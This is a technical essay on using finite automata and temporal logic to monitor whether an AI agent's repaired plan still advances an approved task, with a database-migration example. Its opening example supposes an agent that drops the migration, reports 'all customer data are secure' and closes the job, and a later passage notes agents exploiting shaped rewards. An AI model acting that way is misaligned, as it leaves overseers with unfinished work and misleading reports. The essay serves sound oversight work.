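# Using automata to track whether an agent's repaired plan still advances the approved task

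## Why a repaired plan can obey every rule and still abandon the task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for example by querying a database, running a script or sending an email. For longer jobs, the agent usually starts by planning the steps that should lead from the present situation to the goal. The plan can fail partway through if a server refuses a connection, a file has the wrong format, or someone alters the database while the agent is using it. The agent then changes the remaining steps, which planning researchers call plan repair.

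An overseer, such as a manager or an on-call engineer, approves the job before it begins. They could approve a fixed list of steps, and some jobs require that. But then the agent needs new permission whenever a step fails, often over a detail the overseer neither foresaw nor cares about, such as which of two export formats to use. It is more practical to approve what the task must achieve and what must not happen along the way. The agent then chooses the steps and is allowed to change them, so after a repair it is following a plan that no human has reviewed.

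Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new database. The overseer approves a task in which the agent must back up the customer database, migrate the records, pass a verification check and notify the customers, in that order. The agent may delete the old database, but only after verification has passed. The five relevant events are making the backup (*b*), migrating the records (*m*), passing verification (*v*), notifying the customers (*n*) and deleting the old database (*d*). At most one of these events occurs at each step of the run.

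The agent's first plan is sensible. It will dump the old database to storage, run a migration tool, run a comparison script, and send the emails. The dump works, but the migration tool stops with an error because the new server rejects the date format. The agent repairs its plan by dropping the migration. It copies the backup to a second location, confirms that the copy opens, writes a note that all customer data are secure, and closes the job. Every step of the repaired plan succeeds. The agent has obeyed the only prohibition, since the old database is still there, but no records have moved to the new server. A checker that looks only for a forbidden deletion will find no violation.

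### Safety and liveness

The two halves of such a task correspond to what computer scientists call safety and liveness properties. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) argued that these are essentially different and that a proof of a program's correctness has to cover both. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as deletion before verification. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the records migrating. "Safety" in this sense does not depend on how much harm is at stake, so a rule against sending emails in green type would also be a safety property.

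*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) applies the same two kinds of property to AI agents. In its financial example, a transaction agent must not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk (safety), and every request a user submits must eventually get a final response (liveness).

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever, and a property as a set of runs. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has some finite beginning $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can rescue:

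$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

It is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has at least one continuation that puts the whole run inside $P$:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

If the agent deletes the old database at step 3, before verification has passed, that step breaks the rule, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. But if the agent has not performed the migration *m* after ten steps, or even ten thousand, it could still do so at the next one. Someone watching the run therefore cannot conclude from any finite number of steps that the records will never migrate.

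A deadline changes this by setting a definite moment of failure. If the approval reads "migrate by six o'clock", the overseer can check at six whether the agent has failed. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an essay in the software newsletter Computer Things, classes requirements with a time limit as safety properties. Overseers should probably set deadlines more often than they do. But the overseer still learns of the failure only after the deadline has passed or the run has finished without *m*. Failure is harder to detect while the repair is under way and the overseer could still step in.

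Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The migration task splits cleanly. Its safety half is "no *d* before *v*", and its liveness half is "*b*, then *m*, then *v*, then *n*, eventually". A checker that tests only the safety half is therefore testing half of what the overseer approved, and it is the half that an idle agent satisfies. In the words of Computer Things, a system meets all its safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing". (Deadlines are the exception, as the essay's own examples show.)

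### What a perfect conformance score measures

Researchers have built good tools for the safety half of the problem. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. One rule forbids a retail assistant from opening an order until it has looked up the customer by email, found an account, and matched that account to the order.

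Agent-C keeps a list of every call so far, with its inputs and results. When the language model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the list and passes the list and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver checks whether any continuation of the list could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the proposed call and has the model generate a different one. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a dummy call that only records an error message.

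Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. They report conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the written rules, and utility, the share in which it broke none and also completed what the customer asked for. The table gives both figures for agents running under Agent-C and, in brackets, the utility of the same model without any guard.

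| Model | Conformance, retail and airline | Utility, retail | Utility, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 80.5% (76.5%) | 43.5% (42.0%) |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73.6% (71.0%) | 42.8% (38.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 53.3% (25.5%) | 35.8% (17.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52.8% (17.5%) | 35.2% (14.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 42.1% (11.3%) | 39.3% (12.0%) |

All the runs followed every rule, so the shortfall in the utility columns comes entirely from work the agents did not complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the customer's task incomplete in more than half of its airline runs.

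Agent-C reports conformance and utility separately, and enforcement raised utility for every model in the table. In one case study, blocking an unauthorised lookup led the model to authenticate the customer first, and it then finished the job. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably complete more of these tasks. But the conformance guarantee would also hold for an agent that completed none of them. The proof explicitly covers the dummy error call. No rule mentions that call, so adding it can never make a compliant run non-compliant. Under the retail rules printed in the paper, which forbid a call until some other call has succeeded or some condition holds, an agent that produced only error messages would score 100% for conformance.

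The developer could add "a migration must occur" to the rules, but the rule would take effect only when the model tried to end the session. Agent-C's language has one operator that requires a given call to occur at some point, and another that requires one call to eventually follow another, as closing a file should follow opening it. During the run, though, the solver checks only that some compliant continuation exists. For this kind of rule, one nearly always exists in principle, whatever the state of the servers, so the agent could go on indefinitely without making progress on the migration. If the model then tried to end the session, Agent-C could mark the ending as an error but could not make the migration happen.

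Any gate that works by refusal can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one, as Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) observe in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They attribute their own gate's remaining failures to omissions, and add that most guardrails for agents keep a list of forbidden actions but no record of the task's progress.

An overseer also can't count on the agent to recover on its own after a refusal. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) measured how often two fairly small models recovered from a blocked action on τ-bench. The highest recovery rate was 21%, on simpler procedural tasks, and the rate was close to zero on complex retail tasks. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that blocking 94% of unsafe actions in the verifier-tax work left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct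 in most settings. They warn that this finding rests on a single study, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Results are more encouraging when the agent gets a way forward as well as a refusal. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan against the rules before the first tool call, and when a monitor blocks an action, it shows the agent the steps that remain. On a retail benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.4% success with no violations, compared with 46.5% success for the best competing method. The check also covers some liveness obligations, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A guard that judges one action at a time can block a bad write but can't ensure that the later read happens. Soteria's verifier rejects a plan if any route to a successful end omits the read. Even so, on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use jobs,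 conformance was again 100% but success ranged from 9.3% to 18.6%, depending on the model.

Soteria uses the plan as its record of the remaining work, and a repair rewrites the plan. If the agent drops the migration from its plan, the migration also disappears from that record. The overseer needs a separate record of the approved task that does not change when the plan does.

### Events, traces and a first automaton

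Such a record starts from events. An event is a yes-or-no fact about one step of the run, such as whether verification passed at step 7. A labelling function determines which of the five events occurred at each step from tool calls, error codes and log lines. Its output depends heavily on what it accepts as evidence. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a step counts as done only if there is a valid receipt with a completion code and the current work-order number, so an agent's statement that it has finished has no effect.

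The sequence of events over a run is its trace. A task automaton reads the trace one step at a time and records how much of the approved task is done. It has a finite number of states, with arrows between them, and an event moves the marker along an arrow. The formal definition lists these parts as sets and a function, but a drawing holds the same information:

```
         b          m          v          n
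  (0) ------> (1) ------> (2) ------> (3) ------> ((4))
   |           |           |
   +-----------+-----------+---- d ----> [X]
```

The run starts in state 0, with nothing done. Double brackets mark an accepting state, in which the task counts as complete. If the agent deletes the old database too early, the run enters X, a dead state from which no continuation can complete the task as approved. An event with no arrow out of the current state leaves the state unchanged, so a deletion after verification does not send the run to X.

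The failed repair looks like this when a monitor, the program that reads the trace and reports the task's status, follows it through the drawing:

| Step | What the agent did | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dumped the old database to storage | *b* | 1 |
| 2 | Ran the migration tool, which failed | none | 1 |
| 3 | Copied the backup to a second location | none | 1 |
| 4 | Confirmed that the copy opens | none | 1 |
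| 5 | Wrote the note and closed the job | none | 1 |

The copy in step 3 could arguably count as a second backup and get another *b*, but the state would be 1 either way. The marker never entered X, so the plan obeys the deletion rule, but the marker also never got past the first of four arrows. The automaton now represents both halves of the approval, with safety in the arrows to X and liveness in the remaining distance to state 4.

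Being in state 1 at step 4 does not by itself show that the repair is bad. An agent converting the dates in order to run the migration tool again would also be in state 1, and it would be doing the right thing. Telling these two agents apart takes more than the drawing. Someone first writes the approved task as an automaton and checks with the overseer that it matches what the overseer meant. Engineers then build the labelling function. A monitor needs both to follow the task's state while the agent works. When a plan breaks, that state is the starting point for testing the proposed repair before it runs, whether the agent has patched a single step or made a new plan. Once the repair is running, the monitor checks whether the agent has stopped making progress toward the next required event or is moving further from it.

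## Writing the approved task as an automaton

A drawing with a few arrows is enough to follow one run by hand, but a monitoring program needs a next state for every event in every state, including combinations that nobody thought to draw. The formal definition of an automaton requires its writer to specify all of these next states.

### States, events and the transition table

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts:

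$$\mathcal{A} = (\Sigma,\; Q,\; q_0,\; \delta,\; F)$$

$\Sigma$ is the alphabet, the set of inputs that can arrive at one step. $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ is the initial state, and $F$ is the set of accepting states. The transition function $\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and input, which makes the automaton deterministic. To check a trace, a program starts in $q_0$, applies $\delta$ once per step, and accepts the trace if the last state is in $F$. The definition follows *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), which is about agents that receive new goals partway through a job.

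If several events can happen at the same step, each input is a set of events, so five events give 32 possible inputs. The migration task has at most one event per step, so it needs only six inputs: the five events and "none". *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) uses the same simplification.

With six states and six inputs, the transition function is a table of 36 cells:

| State | Meaning | *b* | *m* | *v* | *n* | *d* | none |
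|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | nothing done | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | X | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | backed up | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | X | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | migrated | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_2$ | X | $q_2$ |
| $q_3$ | verified | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_4$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_4$ | customers notified (accepting) | $q_4$ | $q_4$ | $q_4$ | $q_4$ | $q_4$ | $q_4$ |
| X | dead | X | X | X | X | X | X |

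Only seven cells change the state. A program can find dead states, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) calls sinks, by searching backwards from the accepting states. Any state the search doesn't reach is dead.

Suppose the agent repairs the failed migration sensibly. It converts the dates, runs the tool again, verifies the result, deletes the old database and emails the customers. Writing a dash for a step with no event, the run is:

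$$q_0 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{-} q_1 \xrightarrow{-} q_1 \xrightarrow{m} q_2 \xrightarrow{v} q_3 \xrightarrow{d} q_3 \xrightarrow{n} q_4$$

The automaton accepts this trace. Now suppose the agent deletes the old database to free disk space as soon as the records have moved, and then verifies them against the backup:

$$q_0 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{m} q_2 \xrightarrow{d} X \xrightarrow{v} X \xrightarrow{n} X$$

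All four required events occur, and in the right order, but the deletion came one step too soon.

The cells that leave the state unchanged need as much thought as the others. If the agent migrates before backing up, the *m* leaves the automaton in $q_0$, and the agent has to migrate again after the backup. If it emails the customers on the first day, it breaks no rule but has to email them again after verification. An overseer who thinks a premature email would do real harm should change the top three cells of the *n* column to X. A written list of milestones rarely makes clear whether a premature step is forbidden or just doesn't count.

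### Reward machines, and what changes in monitoring

Much of the work on automata for agents comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea they had first proposed in 2018 (the journal version came out in 2022). Programmers write the reward function, yet the agent normally has to discover by trial and error what it rewards. A reward machine shows the agent the structure of the task:

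$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U,\; u_0,\; F,\; \delta_u,\; \delta_r \rangle, \qquad \delta_u : U \times 2^{P} \to U \cup F$$

$U$ is a finite set of states, $u_0$ is the initial state, $F$ is a separate set of terminal states, and $P$ is the set of events. $2^P$ contains every combination of those events. The state-transition function $\delta_u$ works like $\delta$ in a DFA. A reward machine also has a reward function, $\delta_r$. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r$ gives a number for each state and input. In the full version, it gives each state its own reward function, which can depend on the details of the action. The labelling function $L$ maps the situation before an action, the action, and the situation after it to a set of events.

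In their main example, a simulated robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Fetching the coffee moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$. Reaching the office from $u_1$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration also ends the episode, but with no reward, so reaching a terminal state doesn't always mean success. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by giving each machine a single accepting state. As a simple reward machine, the migration task would have $q_4$ and X as terminal states, with a reward of 1 on the transition into $q_4$ and 0 on all others.

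During training, the machine's state records what the robot has already done, which can affect the reward. Entering the office earns a reward only if the robot has already fetched the coffee, so the reward depends on both the robot's location and the machine's state. The robot can also reuse experience. If it enters the office without coffee, one of the training methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues describe also computes what that move would have earned in every other state of the machine, so the robot learns the way to the office before it needs it.

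A monitor doesn't need the rewards, because the agent is usually a language model that has already finished training and never receives them. Removing them leaves the states, the transitions and the labelling function, so the reward machine becomes an ordinary DFA. (Rewards for partial progress, known as reward shaping, are useful again for comparing repairs.) *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses automata in this way, both to check tool calls before they run and to grade recorded runs afterwards. It keeps the automata separate from the agent's model, so an engineer can replace the model without rewriting the task.

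If a training machine is wrong, the agent learns the wrong behaviour, whereas a mistake in a monitor's automaton causes a false or missed alarm but doesn't change the agent.

### Writing the task as a formula

Instead of filling in a table, one can write the task in a logic and let software build the table. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. Computer scientists designed it for programs that run forever. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines how its meaning changes when every run ends. The version for runs that end is called LTLf.

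| Operator | When it holds at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ (next) | there is a next step, and $\varphi$ holds there | $\mathbf{X}\,v$ |
| weak next | $\varphi$ holds at the next step, or there is no next step | |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step of the trace | $\mathbf{F}\,m$ |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg d$ |
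| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,v$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$ (weak until) | as for until, or $\varphi$ simply holds to the end | $\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,v$ |

A formula is true of a trace if it holds at the first step. The symbols $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\to$ mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

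Once the agent has closed the job, $\mathbf{F}\,m$ is false if no migration has occurred, whereas in an infinite run a migration could still come later. Some formulas also change meaning on finite traces. An overseer who wants the agent to keep verifying might write $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,v$, "always, eventually, *v*". This requires infinitely many verifications on an infinite run, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite one it requires only that the last step be a verification. The conditional form $\mathbf{G}(\psi \to \mathbf{F}\,\varphi)$ keeps its ordinary meaning, for example that a successful check must follow every failed one.

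*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written company procedures into formulas of this kind. In its travel example, the agent may not book a trip until it has checked the distance, a rule written with a weak until. If the distance is under 500 km, the agent may never book a flight for that route. An agent could obey both rules by checking the distance and stopping there, so *MENTOR* also uses $\mathbf{F}$ to require a successful booking before the session ends. Each event includes the origin and destination, because otherwise a short distance on one route would forbid flights on all of them. Similarly, if the agent in the migration task were moving two databases, each event would need to identify its database, because a backup of one does not protect the other.

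A natural first attempt at the migration task joins the ordered milestones to the deletion rule:

$$\varphi_1 = \mathbf{F}\big(b \wedge \mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))\big) \;\wedge\; (\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,v)$$

It looks right, but it doesn't match the table. Suppose the agent runs the comparison script before it has migrated anything, with both connections pointing at the old database by mistake. The tables match, and the log records a *v*. The agent then makes the backup, deletes the old database, loads the records onto the new server from the backup, verifies them and notifies the customers. The trace is *v, b, d, m, v, n*, and $\varphi_1$ accepts it, because the meaningless first *v* has already lifted the ban on deletion. In the table the same trace reaches X at the third step. To match the table, the formula has to keep the ban in force until a verification that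 follows a migration that follows a backup:

$$\varphi_2 = \neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,\Big(b \wedge \big(\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(m \wedge (\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)))\big)\Big)$$

The smallest automaton for $\varphi_1$ has nine states because it must separately record whether any *v* has occurred. The smallest automaton for $\varphi_2$ has the six states in the table.

### From formula to automaton

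*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Each state is a set of requirements still to satisfy. When the first *b* arrives, for example, the automaton can either count it as the backup that $\varphi_2$ requires or leave that requirement for a later *b* to satisfy.

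The standard subset construction then makes the automaton deterministic. Each new state is a set of old states, so it covers all the possibilities still open. Finally, software merges any states that no future input could distinguish. In this example, waiting for a later backup never helps, so this step removes that possibility.

Each state of the finished automaton corresponds to a formula for what remains to be done:

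| State | What remains |
|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $\varphi_2$ |
| $q_1$ | $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(m \wedge (\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)))$ |
| $q_2$ | $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$ |
| $q_3$ | $\mathbf{F}\,n$ |
| $q_4$ | true (nothing) |
| X | false (impossible) |

Anand and colleagues label the states of their structure in the same way. A monitor can use these formulas without building the automaton.

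In the worst case, the first stage of the translation can produce exponentially many states, and the subset construction can add a second exponential, so a formula of size $k$ may need on the order of $2^{2^k}$ states. For $\varphi_2$, which has 13 distinct subformulas, this estimate is $2^{2^{13}}$, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, but the actual automaton has only six states.

The gap is so large because only unusual formulas cause the blow-up. "The tenth step from the end was a verification" requires 1,024 states, since the run could end at any step and the automaton's state has to record whether each of the last ten steps was a verification. Approved tasks seldom include conditions like that. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues note that the doubly exponential case is rare in practice. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), only 30 of 1,145 benchmark problems from a synthesis competition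 reached the five-minute limit while the software was still building the automata. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites measurements in which the smallest deterministic automata were orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that existing tools built, although in the worst case deterministic automata are much larger. These benchmarks aren't drawn from office jobs, but a task with four milestones and one prohibition is far simpler than most of them. For large formulas, some tools build only the states they need, as *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes.

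Some rules are easier to write in the past tense, such as "whenever *d* occurs, a *v* has already occurred". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that a task written entirely with past operators from the start avoids one of the two exponentials. The saving may be mostly theoretical, because it rests on a result about automata that read traces backwards, and *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) found that those were often at least as large as the ordinary ones. Readability is probably the better reason to use the past tense.

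### Choices that decide which repairs count

Two people could write the same approval as different automata, and the agent would then have different repairs open to it.

For a task with half a dozen states, filling in the table directly is often safer than writing a formula, because the writer has to look at every cell. The faulty $\varphi_1$ is an easy formula to write, but in a table its error would be obvious, because the cell for *d* in $q_1$ would lead somewhere other than X. Formulas are better when the approval contains many separate rules. Software can translate each rule into its own small automaton and run them side by side, as Xiao and colleagues do, so that an alarm identifies the broken rule.

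Running a separate automaton for each rule can hide a conflict between rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to delete the old database eventually, and another forbids deleting it after the agent emails customers about the move. If the agent sends the emails first, it can still satisfy either rule alone, but not both. Only the product automaton, whose states are combinations of the separate automata's states, reveals that the task can no longer succeed. Its size can be as large as the sizes of the separate automata multiplied together.

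Converting a table back to a formula is harder. The general method in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) can produce formulas of triply exponential length, and for some automata no formula exists. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can't express "the trace has an even number of steps", though a two-state automaton can. Suppose a single command switches maintenance mode on and off, and the agent must leave it off. The automaton has to track whether the number of switches is odd or even, and no LTLf formula over the switching event can do that. Using a better event, such as "maintenance mode is off", avoids the problem.

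A milestone belongs in the automaton if the overseer would object to its absence. If the only milestone were *n*, the automaton would accept a run in which the agent emailed the customers about a migration that never took place. If the writer added a milestone for exporting the records to a CSV file because the first plan happened to do that, a repair that copies the records directly from one server to the other would get stuck in $q_1$, even though the overseer would have been happy with it. Milestones that only describe the original method make the automaton check for the original plan rather than the approved task.

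In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) measured how prescribing a method affects an agent's performance. They trained agents in a simplified version of Minecraft to fetch either gold, which requires a bridge made of iron or rope, or a gem, which requires an axe. On one map, the agent whose reward machine covered every plan found the quickest solution, which was to fetch the gem in 60 steps. The agent whose machine prescribed the rope bridge needed 63 steps, and the agent whose machine prescribed the iron bridge had still not completed the task after 10 million training steps. Covering every plan slowed learning, but this doesn't matter for a monitor, which doesn't learn. The machine's size can still be a problem, since the number of possible plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

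The migration task fixes the order of its four milestones. An overseer might instead require only that the backup comes first and that verification follows migration, and let the agent notify the customers at any time after the backup. The order might also not matter at all.

| Order of *b, m, v, n* | Orders accepted | States, including X |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 6 |
| *b* first, *m* before *v*, *n* any time after *b* | 3 | 8 |
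| Free | 24 | 17 |

Each extra milestone adds one state to the automaton if the agent must reach the milestones in a strict order, but doubles the number of states if the agent can reach them in any order. With a free order, the automaton has to record which set of milestones the agent has reached, and ten milestones make 1,024 possible sets. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small automaton of this kind for a robot that may collect the coffee and the mail in either order.

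The extra freedom matters most when something breaks. If the new server is down for a day, an agent under the middle rule can notify the customers in the meantime, while an agent under the strict rule can't advance the task until the server returns. Varricchione and colleagues warn that people who write detailed specifications tend to constrain the order more than they intend.

The automaton in the table treats progress as permanent, even though an achievement can be lost. Once it is in $q_3$, it stays there until the customers get their email, even if the agent meanwhile restores the new server from yesterday's snapshot and wipes out the migrated records. If the agent then sent the emails, the automaton would move to $q_4$ even though the database was empty. The simulated Minecraft world does account for such losses. Building a bridge uses up the wood, so "has wood" becomes false again.

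The migration task could have a sixth event, *r*, for undoing the migration. Arrows on *r* from $q_2$ and $q_3$ back to $q_1$ would let the agent roll back a bad migration and try again, but it would have to migrate and verify a second time before its emails count. Arrows on *r* to X would forbid rollback, which would rule out some of the best repairs. The same choice arises for deleting the backup, which an agent short of disk space may well do.

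### What a finite automaton cannot express

A finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose an automaton has 100 states and reads a log in which the agent migrates between 0 and 100 records. There are 101 possible totals, so at least two of them leave the automaton in the same state, and it can't distinguish them afterward. A finite automaton therefore can't enforce "send one notification for each migrated record" when nobody knows the number of records in advance. If the company has exactly 10,000 customers, an automaton with 10,001 states can count the notifications, but it would be tedious for an overseer to read.

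*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters. Its example task is to observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as A. A machine with one counter and two non-terminal states can handle this. Each A adds one to the counter, B switches the state, each C subtracts one, and the task is complete when the counter reaches zero. The same design would add one for each migrated record and subtract one for each notification. It would also accept a run in which the agent emailed a single customer 10,000 times, because the counter doesn't track which customers were notified.

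More expressive machines are harder to analyse. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general procedure can determine whether such a machine can still reach an accepting state, so a monitor cannot recognise every dead state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a machine of intermediate power with a single stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must retrace its route to the exit. An agent that must undo its configuration changes in reverse order faces the same kind of task.

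For monitoring, keeping the numbers outside the automaton is usually simpler. Xiao and colleagues store counts and totals separately and give the automaton only the results of comparisons, such as whether the number of calls to a tool is still within its limit. In the migration task, *n* could mean "every customer in the new database has received an email". The labelling function does the counting, and the automaton still has six states. The drawback is that the automaton can't distinguish 9,999 emails sent out of 10,000 from none.

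Numeric reward machines were designed to fill that gap. In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) study an agent that has to visit three objects in order. One version of the machine adds an event for "the distance to the next object has decreased". Another sets the reward at each step to the negative of the distance. The agent learned faster with either version than with the ordinary machine. In both, yes-or-no events still move the machine from state to state, and the number only shows progress within a state. A monitor could track the number of records still to copy in the same way.

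Such measures need care because, as Levina and colleagues show, an agent can earn more by going back and forth than by arriving if the reward for getting closer is too large. Their example is a map on which every move brings the agent closer to one of two targets. With a final reward $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, the reward for getting closer must stay below $R(1-\gamma)$. This limit is 0.1 when $R$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Likewise, an agent that repeatedly copies and deletes a record keeps producing "fewer records remaining" events.

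Counters and stacks don't help an automaton check conditions about what could happen, such as a requirement that the agent always be able to restore the old database. De Giacomo and Vardi note that logics of this kind describe the actual run, not other possible runs, and the same is true of an automaton that reads only the trace. Instead, the overseer has to require an event that the trace can record, such as a successful test restore from the backup.

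## Checking that the automaton says what the approver meant

Before the agent starts work, someone has to turn the overseer's request into a formula or a table, and the overseer has to confirm that it is correct. The formula may not match the request, and the overseer may misread it and approve it. A monitor can't detect either mistake later, because it can only compare the run with the faulty automaton.

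### An early verification that lifts the ban

The first formula for the migration task contains an error of this kind:

$$\varphi_1 = \mathbf{F}\big(b \wedge \mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))\big) \;\wedge\; (\neg d\,\mathbf{W}\,v)$$

An overseer could easily have put the request in the same terms, as four milestones in order with no deletion until verification. But, as in the earlier example, an empty first *v* lifts the ban on deletion. In the run below, the agent tries out its comparison script before making the backup, and later deletes the old database before anyone knows whether the migration worked.

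| Step | Event | State in the transition table | Milestones counted by $\varphi_1$ | Ban on deletion in $\varphi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *v* | $q_0$ | 0 | lifted |
| 2 | *b* | $q_1$ | 1 | lifted |
| 3 | *m* | $q_2$ | 2 | lifted |
| 4 | *d* | X | 2 | lifted |
| 5 | *v* | X | 3 | lifted |
| 6 | *n* | X | 4 (accepts) | lifted |

A program can find such a trace automatically by running the two automata side by side on the same events and searching for a trace on which their verdicts differ. The table's six states and the nine states of the automaton for $\varphi_1$ make 54 pairs, but only 14 of them can occur. The verdicts differ in only one of those 14, where the table is in state X and the automaton for $\varphi_1$ has counted all four milestones. The shortest traces that reach this pair have six events, and there are five of them, including *v, b, m, d, v, n*.

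The comparison also works on two formulas, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses it to grade machine translations. Formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ mean the same if no trace satisfies $\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$ and no trace satisfies $\neg\varphi \wedge \psi$. Testing the two halves separately shows the direction of an error. Every trace that the transition table accepts satisfies $\varphi_1$, but so do some traces that the table rejects, so $\varphi_1$ is too permissive. This is the worse error for a monitor, because a formula that is too strict at least produces false alarms that somebody will look into.

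The formula $\varphi_2$, given earlier, corrects the error. Some readers will find a version with a past operator easier. Let $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$ ("once") mean that $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier step:

$$\varphi_3 = \mathbf{F}\big(b \wedge \mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(d \to \mathbf{O}(v \wedge \mathbf{O}(m \wedge \mathbf{O}\,b))\big)$$

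This keeps the deletion rule separate from the milestones, so a reader can check it alone. The comparison finds no difference between $\varphi_2$, $\varphi_3$ and the table. (The simpler past-tense rule, "whenever *d* occurs, a *v* has already occurred", has the same fault as $\varphi_1$.)

The program found the error only because one of the two encodings was right. If the person who filled in the table had made the same mistake, the encodings would have matched and the program would have missed the error. When two encodings differ, the program can't determine which one the overseer wanted.

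### How often language models mistranslate a request

An overseer who doesn't know temporal logic will probably ask a language model to write the formula. Models nearly always write a well-formed formula, but often the wrong one.

Quansah and Bonnah report the widest gap between how often formulas are well-formed and how often they have the right meaning. Their system, NeuroNL2LTL, uses a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite a requirement in a restricted English, in which each keyword stands for one logical operator. A fixed program converts the restricted English to logic. Spot, a standard tool for analysing temporal formulas, then rejects any formula that no run could satisfy or that every run satisfies, and a repair module tries to fix the rejected formulas. Training rewarded the model for formulas that passed these checks. On requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, medical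 devices and build pipelines, 93.7% of the outputs were well-formed but only 27.8% matched the reference formula in meaning.

The automatic checks caught 28.4% of the errors. The rest were coherent formulas with the wrong meaning. Only about a third of the formulas that passed every check were right. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. In 41%, an operator covered too much or too little of the formula, and in 28% the model had used the wrong temporal operator, most often weak until instead of until. The error in $\varphi_1$ is arguably also one of scope, because $\varphi_1$ puts the ban on deletion alongside the sequence of milestones when it belongs inside the sequence.

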